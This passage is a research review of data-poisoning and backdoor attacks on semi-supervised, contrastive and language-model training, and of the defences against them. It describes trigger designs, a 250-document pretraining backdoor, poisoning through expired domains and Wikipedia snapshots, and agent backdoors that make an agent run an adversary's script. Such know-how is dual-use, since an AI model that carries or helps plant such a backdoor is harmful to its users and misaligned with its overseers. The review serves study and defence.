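| Small squares | 83.4% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Narcissus | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Faint grid | 99.8% | 88.9% | 88.1% |

The poisoning rate was 5% of all data for the small squares in the two supervised tests and 0.2% everywhere else.

Small square triggers fail even when the image is labelled with the adversary's class, because distortions such as cropping or blanking out part of the image can remove them completely. If the trigger is instead a grid covering the whole image, blanking out a quarter of the image leaves three-quarters of the grid visible.

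Narcissus fails in FixMatch. Shejwalkar and colleagues partly blame cropping, because the attack's pattern does not repeat and a fragment of it may not work as a trigger. But similar distortions hardly affected Narcissus in supervised learning, so the missing labels must matter too. The researchers also suspect that the pattern's sensitivity to noise prevents the poisoned images from getting the right pseudo-labels.

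From these failures, they concluded that a successful trigger has three properties:

- It appears on images that already belong to the adversary's class.
- It covers the whole image.
- It repeats and tolerates noise, so that any surviving part still works.

### A faint grid on correctly labelled pictures

Their own attack puts the grid on pictures of the adversary's class and adds them to the unlabelled set. The grid changes a pixel's brightness by only 10 to 40 levels out of 255. The adversary knows the classes and the training method, but not the type of network or any of the victim's data.

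FixMatch first learns what birds look like from the clean labelled examples, then gives the poisoned birds the pseudo-label "bird" and trains on them. The grid is the same in every poisoned picture, while the birds differ in shape, colour and position, so the grid is the easier feature to learn. Shejwalkar and colleagues tracked the pseudo-labels during training and found that the poisoned images moved to the adversary's class first, and that the attack success rate rose some time later.

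With a poisoning rate of 0.2% of all data, the attack success rates were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| UDA | 81.5% | 95.5% | 57.1% | not tested |
| FixMatch | 88.1% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| FlexMatch | 87.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | not tested |

For UDA on CIFAR-10, the rate was 0.1%. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, it rose from 91.1% to 93.5%, perhaps because the grid helped the network recognise one class.

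The rate of 0.2% means 100 images in each CIFAR dataset. That is 2% of the images in the adversary's class on CIFAR-10, but 20% on CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 images. The high success rates on CIFAR-100 therefore depend on the adversary supplying a fifth of one class.

This attack needs no wrong pseudo-labels during training. The poisoned bird images do show birds, so the cluster assumption can hold throughout. The attack violates the assumption that the unlabelled examples come from the same source as the classifier's later inputs, because the grid appears only on birds during training and the adversary then adds it to images of other classes.

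For the same reason, extra labels offer little protection, since they make the pseudo-labels more accurate and the attack relies on accurate ones. The success rate stayed above 70% for every number of labels tested, and was nearly always above 90% with FixMatch. The attack was weaker when the network was bad at recognising the adversary's class. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, those classes were birds and cats, the two into which Carlini could most easily steer a single image. The success rate also fell to about 65% for frogs and ships, which the network recognised well. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that these classes are so easy to learn that the network can learn them without using the grid.

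Adding more poisoned images doesn't always help either. When they made up between 0.1% and 0.5% of all data, the attack worked best in the middle of that range. With too many, some received arbitrary pseudo-labels, which weakened the link between the grid and the adversary's class. An attack modelled on Carlini's path, using a series of blends between a clean picture and the same picture with a trigger, also did poorly because many of the blends contained too little of the trigger for the network to learn anything from them.

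### Making the pictures harder to recognise

At about the same time, Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, attacked FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. They put a trigger in the four corners of 500 pictures of the adversary's class, or 1% of all data. They also made these pictures harder to recognise so that the network would rely more on the trigger.

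With unaltered pictures, the average attack success rate was 73.7%, but it varied widely between classes. Changing each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255 raised the average to 93.6%. With much larger changes, the attack failed, but in supervised learning success kept rising with the size of the changes because the labels stayed fixed. Blending in a picture from another class had similar effects. The attack worked consistently when the other picture made up 40% of the blend and failed at 60%.

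Connor and Emanuele conclude that the adversary needs most of the poisoned images to be easy enough to get the intended pseudo-label, and a few to be confusing enough to make the network rely on the trigger. In one test, they started with 500 moderately altered pictures of cars. Altering 25 of them much more strongly made the attack slightly more effective, but doing the same to 125 made it fail, because too many of the poisoned images then received confident pseudo-labels from other classes.

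The backdoor also formed more suddenly in FixMatch. The attack success rate stayed low for many training steps and then jumped, whereas in supervised learning it rose gradually. Once the network began to associate the trigger with one class, it assigned that class to poisoned images it had previously labelled differently, and training on them strengthened the association. The process resembles confirmation bias, except that the adversary chose which class the network would favour.

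These results also show that a trigger doesn't have to cover the whole image. A single patch of 8 by 8 pixels, a sixteenth of the picture, succeeded 94.5% of the time, while a patch of 4 by 4 pixels succeeded only 1.4% of the time. Success seems to depend on enough of the trigger surviving the distortions. Smaller triggers may also need more poisoned images. Connor and Emanuele's corner trigger failed when less than 0.6% of all data was poisoned, whereas the grid usually worked at 0.2%.

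They also tested UDA, which trains on the network's probabilities instead of a hard pseudo-label. For one class, the attack succeeded 59% of the time against UDA and more than 99% against FixMatch. The test was preliminary, but Carlini also found FixMatch the easiest of the recent methods to poison.

### Defences designed for labelled data

Some established defences search for poisoned examples within each labelled class, so they can't be applied directly to unlabelled data. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested five others that don't depend on the training method. Four of them try to remove the backdoor or prevent it from forming:

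- Fine-tuning trains the finished network further on clean labelled examples.
- Fine-pruning first removes the parts of the network that clean examples don't activate.
- Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the original to match the copy's internal responses.
- Anti-backdoor learning looks for examples that the network learns unusually fast and trains it to unlearn them.

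These are the results against the grid, using FixMatch:

| Defence | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, house numbers | Attack success, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 88.1% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.9% | 81.5% | 93.4% | 95.2% |
| Fine-pruning | 91.7% | 82.6% | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.4% | 64.0% | 82.3% | 92.1% |
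| Anti-backdoor learning | 93.2% | 89.3% | 94.0% | 97.1% |

Fine-tuning has little effect, partly because the clean examples don't contain the grid and so provide no direct evidence that it is misleading. Anti-backdoor learning fails because strong distortions make the poisoned images about as hard to fit as the clean ones, so their losses are similar.

The fifth defence, Strip, checks inputs after training. It alters an input heavily and flags it if the prediction stays the same, since a trigger may determine the prediction whatever else is in the picture. Strip caught over 90% of house-number images containing the trigger with FixMatch, where the backdoor was strongest. It failed in the other three cases tested, where the attack success rate was between 84% and 88%.

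In the 2023 version of their paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that users should inspect or process unlabelled data before training on them, or use methods designed to resist poisoning. Poisoned pictures would be hard to spot by eye, because the pattern is faint and the content of the picture looks normal.

### Blurring, ruling out and mixing

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, combine three changes to semi-supervised training in a defence they call Backdoor Invalidator.

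The first change blurs every image, labelled or not, by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. In a simplified version with one row of pixels, each pixel has a weight of a half and its two neighbours a quarter each. A fine grid with brightness levels of 100, 130, 100 and 130 becomes 115 throughout. The edge of an object, with levels of 100, 100, 200 and 200, becomes 100, 125, 175 and 200, which is softer but still visible.

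The second change applies early in training, when backdoors usually form. Instead of learning which class an unlabelled image belongs to, the network learns which classes it does not belong to. If p_j is the probability that the network gives to class j, the method marks the image as "not j" with probability

(1 − p_j) × s

where s is the share of unlabelled images that get the same prediction after weak and strong distortion. Suppose the probabilities are 70% for "bird", 20% for "plane" and 10% for "dog", and s is 0.5. The method then rules out "bird" with a probability of 15%, "plane" with 40% and "dog" with 45%. Early in training s is low, so the method rules out few classes.

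Wang and colleagues argue that a network can easily learn to connect a trigger to one class, but that it is much harder to learn that the trigger rules out all the others. Ruling out every other class is the same as choosing the remaining one, so this difficulty probably delays the backdoor more than it prevents it. A delay may be enough if it lets the network learn the natural features first. Wang and colleagues' experiments support this, since a network already trained on clean ImageNet pictures was much less vulnerable, especially in the first 100,000 steps. Connor and Emanuele found that training first on the labelled examples alone lowered the attack success rate only slightly.

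The third change comes later in training, when the method returns to ordinary pseudo-labels. The method then blends images and their labels as MixMatch does, pairing each confidently classified unlabelled image with a labelled one that makes up at least half of the blend. For example, a blend of 60% labelled horse and 40% poisoned bird gets the label "60% horse, 40% bird". In this blend the trigger appears more with "horse" than with "bird", and over many blends it appears with every class. Connor and Emanuele had already suggested that defenders might use this weakness.

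In tests against the grid, the three changes had different costs:

| Changes added to FixMatch | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Attack success, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 93.8% | 71.1% | 91.8% |
| Blurring | 92.6% | 8.9% | 59.4% | 11.2% |
| Ruling out classes | 86.4% | 1.2% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Mixing | 93.9% | 26.7% | 70.4% | 53.8% |
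| Blurring and ruling out | 84.1% | 0.4% | 51.3% | 0.3% |
| All three | 93.4% | 2.5% | 65.4% | 3.2% |

Ruling out classes and blurring provide most of the protection but reduce accuracy. Mixing restores much of the lost accuracy but only a little of the backdoor.

Wang and colleagues tested five attacks on four image collections, poisoning 0.2% of all data. They report that the defence cut the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. These averages seem to include only the two strongest attacks, the grid and another faint pattern that covers the whole image. The other three, DeHiB, Narcissus and the small squares, seldom worked well even without a defence.

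With FixMatch and the grid, clean accuracy fell by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and almost six points on CIFAR-100, but rose slightly on house numbers and STL-10. The abstract's claim that the defence does not sacrifice clean accuracy is therefore nearly true for three of the collections, but not for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result used 4,000 labels. With 40 labels, clean accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 86% to 89% for FixMatch in Sohn and colleagues' tests on clean data. The defence therefore reduces accuracy most when labels are scarce, which is when people most need semi-supervised learning.

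Larger attacks had some success. The grid worked 7.6% of the time when it was on half of the pictures in one CIFAR-10 class, and 21.3% of the time when it was on all the pictures in one CIFAR-100 class.

### What the theorem covers

Wang and colleagues also prove that learning which classes to rule out can lead to the same classifier as ordinary training. Suppose there are ten classes, and each image comes with one class that it does not belong to, chosen at random from the nine wrong ones. The probability that class j is the one ruled out is then

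e_j = (1 − p_j) / 9

so p_j = 1 − 9e_j. A network that estimates the e_j correctly therefore also provides the class probabilities. The general theorem replaces the nine equal chances with a table of probabilities, and requires that the calculation can be reversed in this way. It also assumes that minimising the training error would produce the true class probabilities.

A second theorem puts an upper bound on the error with finite data. This bound approaches zero only if both kinds of data grow indefinitely and the errors in the pseudo-labels vanish. Neither theorem accounts for a trigger, so they support the method's accuracy but don't guarantee that it will stop a backdoor.

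The evidence for security is therefore experimental, and Wang and colleagues did not test the defence against an adversary who adapted to it. This matters most for the blurring, which assumes the trigger consists of fine detail. A pattern of broad, soft stripes would also cover the image and repeat, but blurring would remove less of it. The other two changes don't depend on the trigger's shape and might still help. The defence also assumes the labelled set is clean. Wang and colleagues had trouble combining it with existing methods for finding poisoned labelled examples because there were so few labels.

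### Changing only the fine detail

Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, clean the unlabelled images before training, without changing the training method. Their method, UPure, uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad to rapidly alternating. The broad waves carry most of what the picture shows, while a trigger in the form of a fine grid lies mainly in the rapid ones. UPure changes only the most rapid waves, then converts the result back into an image.

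Lee and colleagues tried three ways of changing these waves: setting them to zero, replacing them with those from another image, and adding random noise. The method needs no extra clean labels and doesn't have to identify which images are poisoned. In tests with five semi-supervised methods and four image collections, it reduced the attack success rate from as much as 99.78% to 0%, with a slight loss of accuracy.

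The UPure paper also calculates a lower limit on the probability that the trigger fails. It assumes that a repetitive trigger stops working once the defence has changed a certain number of the rapid waves. If each wave changes independently with a known probability, the chance of changing enough of them can be calculated as for repeated coin tosses. The assumption about rapid waves suits a trigger such as a fine grid, but the limit gives no assurance against a trigger made of broader waves, which UPure leaves alone to preserve the picture.

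### Data that nobody can inspect

In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. In the semi-supervised version, the server uses a few labelled examples to train a model that assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled data on the devices. *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data* (2020) warns that the system normally uses these pseudo-labels without checking them. Poisoned data on a device can therefore gradually make the shared model worse at assigning them. Shejwalkar and colleagues advise inspecting the data, but the server can't do this because the data never leave the devices.

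Backdoors can also arise in training without labels. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* considers an adversary who adds a small share of poisoned images to the training set of a network that groups images. The adversary knows the network's architecture and training objective and can design the poisoned images to suit them, but can't interfere with the training itself.

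## Poisoned pretraining data, 2021 to 2026

The methods described so far mostly train on labelled and unlabelled examples together. It is now more common to train on them in two stages. In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from a large unlabelled collection by solving a task whose answers come from the data, such as predicting the next word of a text. In fine-tuning, the network then trains on a small labelled set. The results are sometimes as good as those of the semi-supervised methods that Zhang, Mai and colleagues tested.

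The risk from unlabelled data remains. One organisation often pretrains a network that many others fine-tune, so poisoned pretraining data can affect classifiers whose builders never saw that data.

### What belongs together

Contrastive learning is a common way to pretrain on images. A network called an encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for two altered copies of the same picture more alike, and the lists for different pictures less alike. The usual measure of similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two lists when each is treated as an arrow. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If z_i and z_i′ are the lists for the two copies of picture i, a simple version of the loss is

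−log [exp(sim(z_i, z_i′)/τ) / Σ over j of exp(sim(z_i, z_j′)/τ)]

The sum covers every picture in the batch, and a smaller τ makes differences in similarity count for more.

In a batch of four pictures with τ = 0.5, a picture with a similarity of 0.8 to its own second copy and 0.1 to each of the other three has a loss of 0.55. If training changes these similarities to 0.9 and 0, the loss falls to 0.40. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) describes pulling the two copies together as alignment and pushing different pictures apart as uniformity. Without uniformity, the encoder could give every picture the same list of numbers.

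CLIP applies the same idea to pictures and their captions, with one encoder for each. It can then classify a picture without labelled examples by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest.

Contrastive pretraining replaces the cluster assumption with the assumption that two altered copies of an input, or an image and its caption, belong together. Consistency training also relies on altered copies, and co-training relies on two views of one page, but contrastive pretraining does not use a fixed list of classes. Fine-tuning depends on the cluster assumption again, because a few labels are enough only if the encoder has already placed the pictures of each class close together. An adversary can disrupt this grouping by supplying pairs that do not belong together.

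### False captions

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models like CLIP. To make such a model classify a particular photograph as a basketball, the adversary posts the photograph several times, each with a different caption about basketball. Captions work much like labels here, so the adversary doesn't need the path of blended images that Carlini used against FixMatch.

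The captions have to vary so that training changes the photograph's list of numbers. Training could fit a single false pair by changing only the caption's list, but when many captions are paired with the same photograph, it is simpler to change the photograph's list.

Poisoning three pictures in a collection of 3 million captioned ones made a model trained on it put a random photograph into a chosen class, out of 1,000, in 40% of trials. That poisoning rate is about a thousandth of the rate in Carlini's attack on semi-supervised learning. A backdoor needed more poisoned pictures. With 300, or 0.01% of the collection, adding a patch that covered less than 1% of an image caused the intended misclassification about half the time.

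Carlini and Terzis then varied the size of the collection. To save computation, they measured how similar the encoder's outputs were for pictures with the trigger, instead of how often the attack succeeded. The effect of 300 poisoned pictures was almost the same in collections of 50,000 and 3 million. The effect of 75 weakened only when the collection exceeded a million. Larger networks were also easier to poison. The backdoor never worked in a network with 1 million parameters, but worked consistently in one with 30 million.

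### Two crops of one picture

When the pretraining set has no captions, the adversary can poison only the pictures. The simplest attack pastes a trigger onto pictures of the adversary's class, as in the attacks on FixMatch. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (2022) that this links the trigger to the class only weakly, because both altered copies come from the same picture of that class.

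Zhang and colleagues' attack, CorruptEncoder, uses random cropping, the most important alteration in contrastive learning. The adversary cuts out an object of the chosen class, such as a dog, and pastes it onto an unrelated background beside the trigger. If one crop contains only part of the dog and the other contains the trigger without the dog, training makes the encoder's lists of numbers for the two crops more alike. Zhang and colleagues calculated which layout makes such a pair of crops most likely. When the dog and trigger are side by side, the background should be as tall as the dog and about twice as wide, with the dog at one edge and the trigger in the middle of the other half.

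The adversary needed three photographs of the chosen class and 650 poisoned images, which made up 0.5% of the pretraining set. Across four classification tasks, the attack succeeded on 72% to 96% of images with the trigger, compared with 44% to 77% for the best earlier attack and 1% to 14% for the simple attack. Accuracy on images without the trigger changed by at most about one percentage point.

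The adversary doesn't need to know the later task's other classes. With one poisoned encoder, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time in each of three classifiers that included the chosen class. However, the attack may fail if the later classifier doesn't recognise the objects that the adversary cut out.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted the attack to captioned pictures. Half of the poisoned pairs link the trigger to the name of the class, and the other half link the name to real objects of that class. This helps when few captions mention the class. For three such classes, the success rate was almost zero with Carlini and Terzis's attack and 57% to 89% with the new one.

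*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains why such poisoned pictures are hard to isolate. The encoder learns their ordinary content and the trigger together, so the loss on them tends to fall about as fast as the loss on clean pictures. Anti-backdoor learning failed in the FixMatch tests for a similar reason.

### Clustering without any labels

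*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (October 2026) concerns networks that never receive labels, even for fine-tuning. Besides the contrastive loss, they have a second loss that favours putting both copies of a picture in the same cluster. A trigger that remains in both copies is easy to match, and the second loss then helps group the pictures that contain it.

In the main experiments, each class had its own trigger during training, and the test pictures carried the trigger of a different class. These are the clustering accuracies when 10% of the training pictures were poisoned:

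| Collection | Unpoisoned network, clean inputs | Poisoned network, clean inputs | Poisoned network, triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 89.5% | 88.4% | 73.3% |
| STL-10 | 74.8% | 76.5% | 10.4% |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 36.6% | 25.1% | 10.1% |

The triggers lowered an unpoisoned network's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so the damage came from the poisoned training. On the dog breeds, accuracy on clean inputs also fell sharply at this rate, which might reveal the attack.

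The attack needs much more poisoned data than CorruptEncoder, and it disrupts the clusters without steering pictures into a chosen cluster. The victim trains without labels, but the researchers used the true classes to decide which trigger each training picture received. A real adversary would have to sort the pictures some other way, perhaps by eye.

The researchers also tested a defence that trains the poisoned network to imitate a clean one on a screened tenth of the data. This raised accuracy on triggered ImageNet-10 pictures from 73.3% to 85.8%, still below the unpoisoned network's 89.0%. But anyone who already has a clean network for the task could use that instead.

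### Searching for the trigger

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, developed PatchSearch, which needs neither labels nor a trusted set of clean pictures. It looks for small patches that have an unusually large effect on the encoder:

1. Train an encoder on the suspect data and use it to sort the pictures into 1,000 clusters.
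2. For a sample of pictures, find the patch that contributes most to putting each one in its cluster.
3. Paste that patch onto 1,000 other pictures and count how many move to the same cluster.
4. Continue the search in the clusters with the highest counts, then train a detector on the 20 most suspicious patches.
5. Remove every picture that the detector flags and train a new encoder.

In a test against the simple attack, with 650 poisoned pictures among 127,000, PatchSearch lowered the attack success rate on one type of encoder from 34.5% to 0.8%, close to the 0.5% for an encoder trained on clean data. The detector caught 99% of the poisoned pictures. About half of the pictures it removed were clean, but it removed only about 1,600, so accuracy hardly changed. A simpler defence, pasting pieces of other pictures into the training images, lowered the success rate to 4.9%.

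PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the picture. Zhang and colleagues found that it caught only 37% of CorruptEncoder's poisoned pictures, because their varied backgrounds made the trigger harder to isolate. When the researchers replaced the patch with a large, faint pattern, PatchSearch caught 17 of 650, and that version of the attack had a 72% success rate.

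Zhang and colleagues' own defence takes both crops from nearby parts of a picture, so they usually show the same things. It cut CorruptEncoder's success rate from 90% to 1%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 61% to 56%. Allowing the crops to be further apart restored the accuracy, but the attack then succeeded 84% of the time.

### 250 documents

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. An adversary can therefore write documents in which a trigger comes before the text they want the model to produce.

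In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many such documents an attack needs. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

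The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. One likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model no evidence against what it learns from the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

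Producing gibberish is a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour. Souly and colleagues also found the same pattern when they trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They did not establish whether more complex behaviour would require more documents.

### Getting poisoned pages into the data

An adversary also has to get the poisoned data into somebody's training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied two ways of doing this.

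One way to poison pretraining data is to buy expired domain names. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the pictures, so whoever buys an expired domain can put new pictures at its addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. The buyer can't change the captions but can choose addresses whose captions mention the desired class. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 pictures made the model assign a chosen image to that class 60% of the time.

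These collections remain in use long after their release. Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains and in six months recorded over 800 downloads that an adversary could have poisoned, though they did not poison anything themselves.

The other way exploits Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which many developers use as training text. The snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an adversary can edit an article just before it is copied. Volunteers often remove malicious edits within minutes, but the snapshot will still contain this one. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that the attack could work for 6.5% of English articles, though edit limits and account blocks would probably lower that share in practice.

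Checking each download against a digital fingerprint of the original file stops the first attack, and six of the ten collections studied now provide fingerprints. But this also rejects files changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. In one collection of 3.3 million pictures from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints. Waiting a day before finalising a Wikipedia snapshot would let volunteers remove about 90% of the malicious edits they eventually catch, compared with 50% after five minutes.

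Neither defence works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to remove bad pages. Victoria Graf's group has since found that poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines, according to a 2026 paper on agents by Xinyan Hu and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of the expired-domain attack in two collections and found none.

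### What clean fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning on clean labels can weaken a backdoor in an image encoder without removing it. Tejankar and colleagues used about 13 labelled pictures per class. When they trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged poisoned encoder, it assigned 1,709 of 4,950 triggered test pictures to the adversary's class. When they fine-tuned the whole network, it still assigned 686 to that class, compared with 18 when the same pictures had no trigger. Larger adjustments could erase more of the backdoor, but also more of the useful knowledge in the network.

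The result depends on how the encoder was pretrained. After fine-tuning with the same share of labels, a classifier whose encoder had learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures assigned 98 triggered pictures to the adversary's class, on average over four classes. With ten times as many labels, it assigned 40.

Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining a language model on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The rate depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed in. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, although Hu and colleagues cite their study as evidence that such backdoors survive it.

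In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested pretraining poisoning on agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the adversary's website. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then gave the models clean training, first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with rewards for completing tasks.

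One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the adversary would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The table gives the share of triggered prompts for which the finished agent produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
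|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The later training did little to remove the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the largest model produced the command 92.0% of the time after training on example answers and 92.7% at the end of training. The pretrained model had seldom produced the command because it had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations, so the first stage of clean training made the backdoor more effective. On a standard test set of clean prompts, the agents never produced the command.

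These results came from poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as in a note about a software update. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent were much less effective, reaching 3.2% with the file-path trigger in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can overwrite a learned way of responding more easily than a learned fact. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out because they look like normal technical writing.

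At least at these model sizes, the attack needed far more documents to work well than the 250 that Souly and colleagues found were enough for gibberish, a simpler behaviour. A rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. In a single run with the rare string and 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts.

Hu and colleagues consider controlling what the agent does more practical than filtering, which would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. They recommend restricting the agent's permissions and checking risky commands before they run. These measures can work even if nobody finds the poisoned documents, but they suit agents better than classifiers, because a wrong class label, unlike a command to download a script, may not look suspicious.
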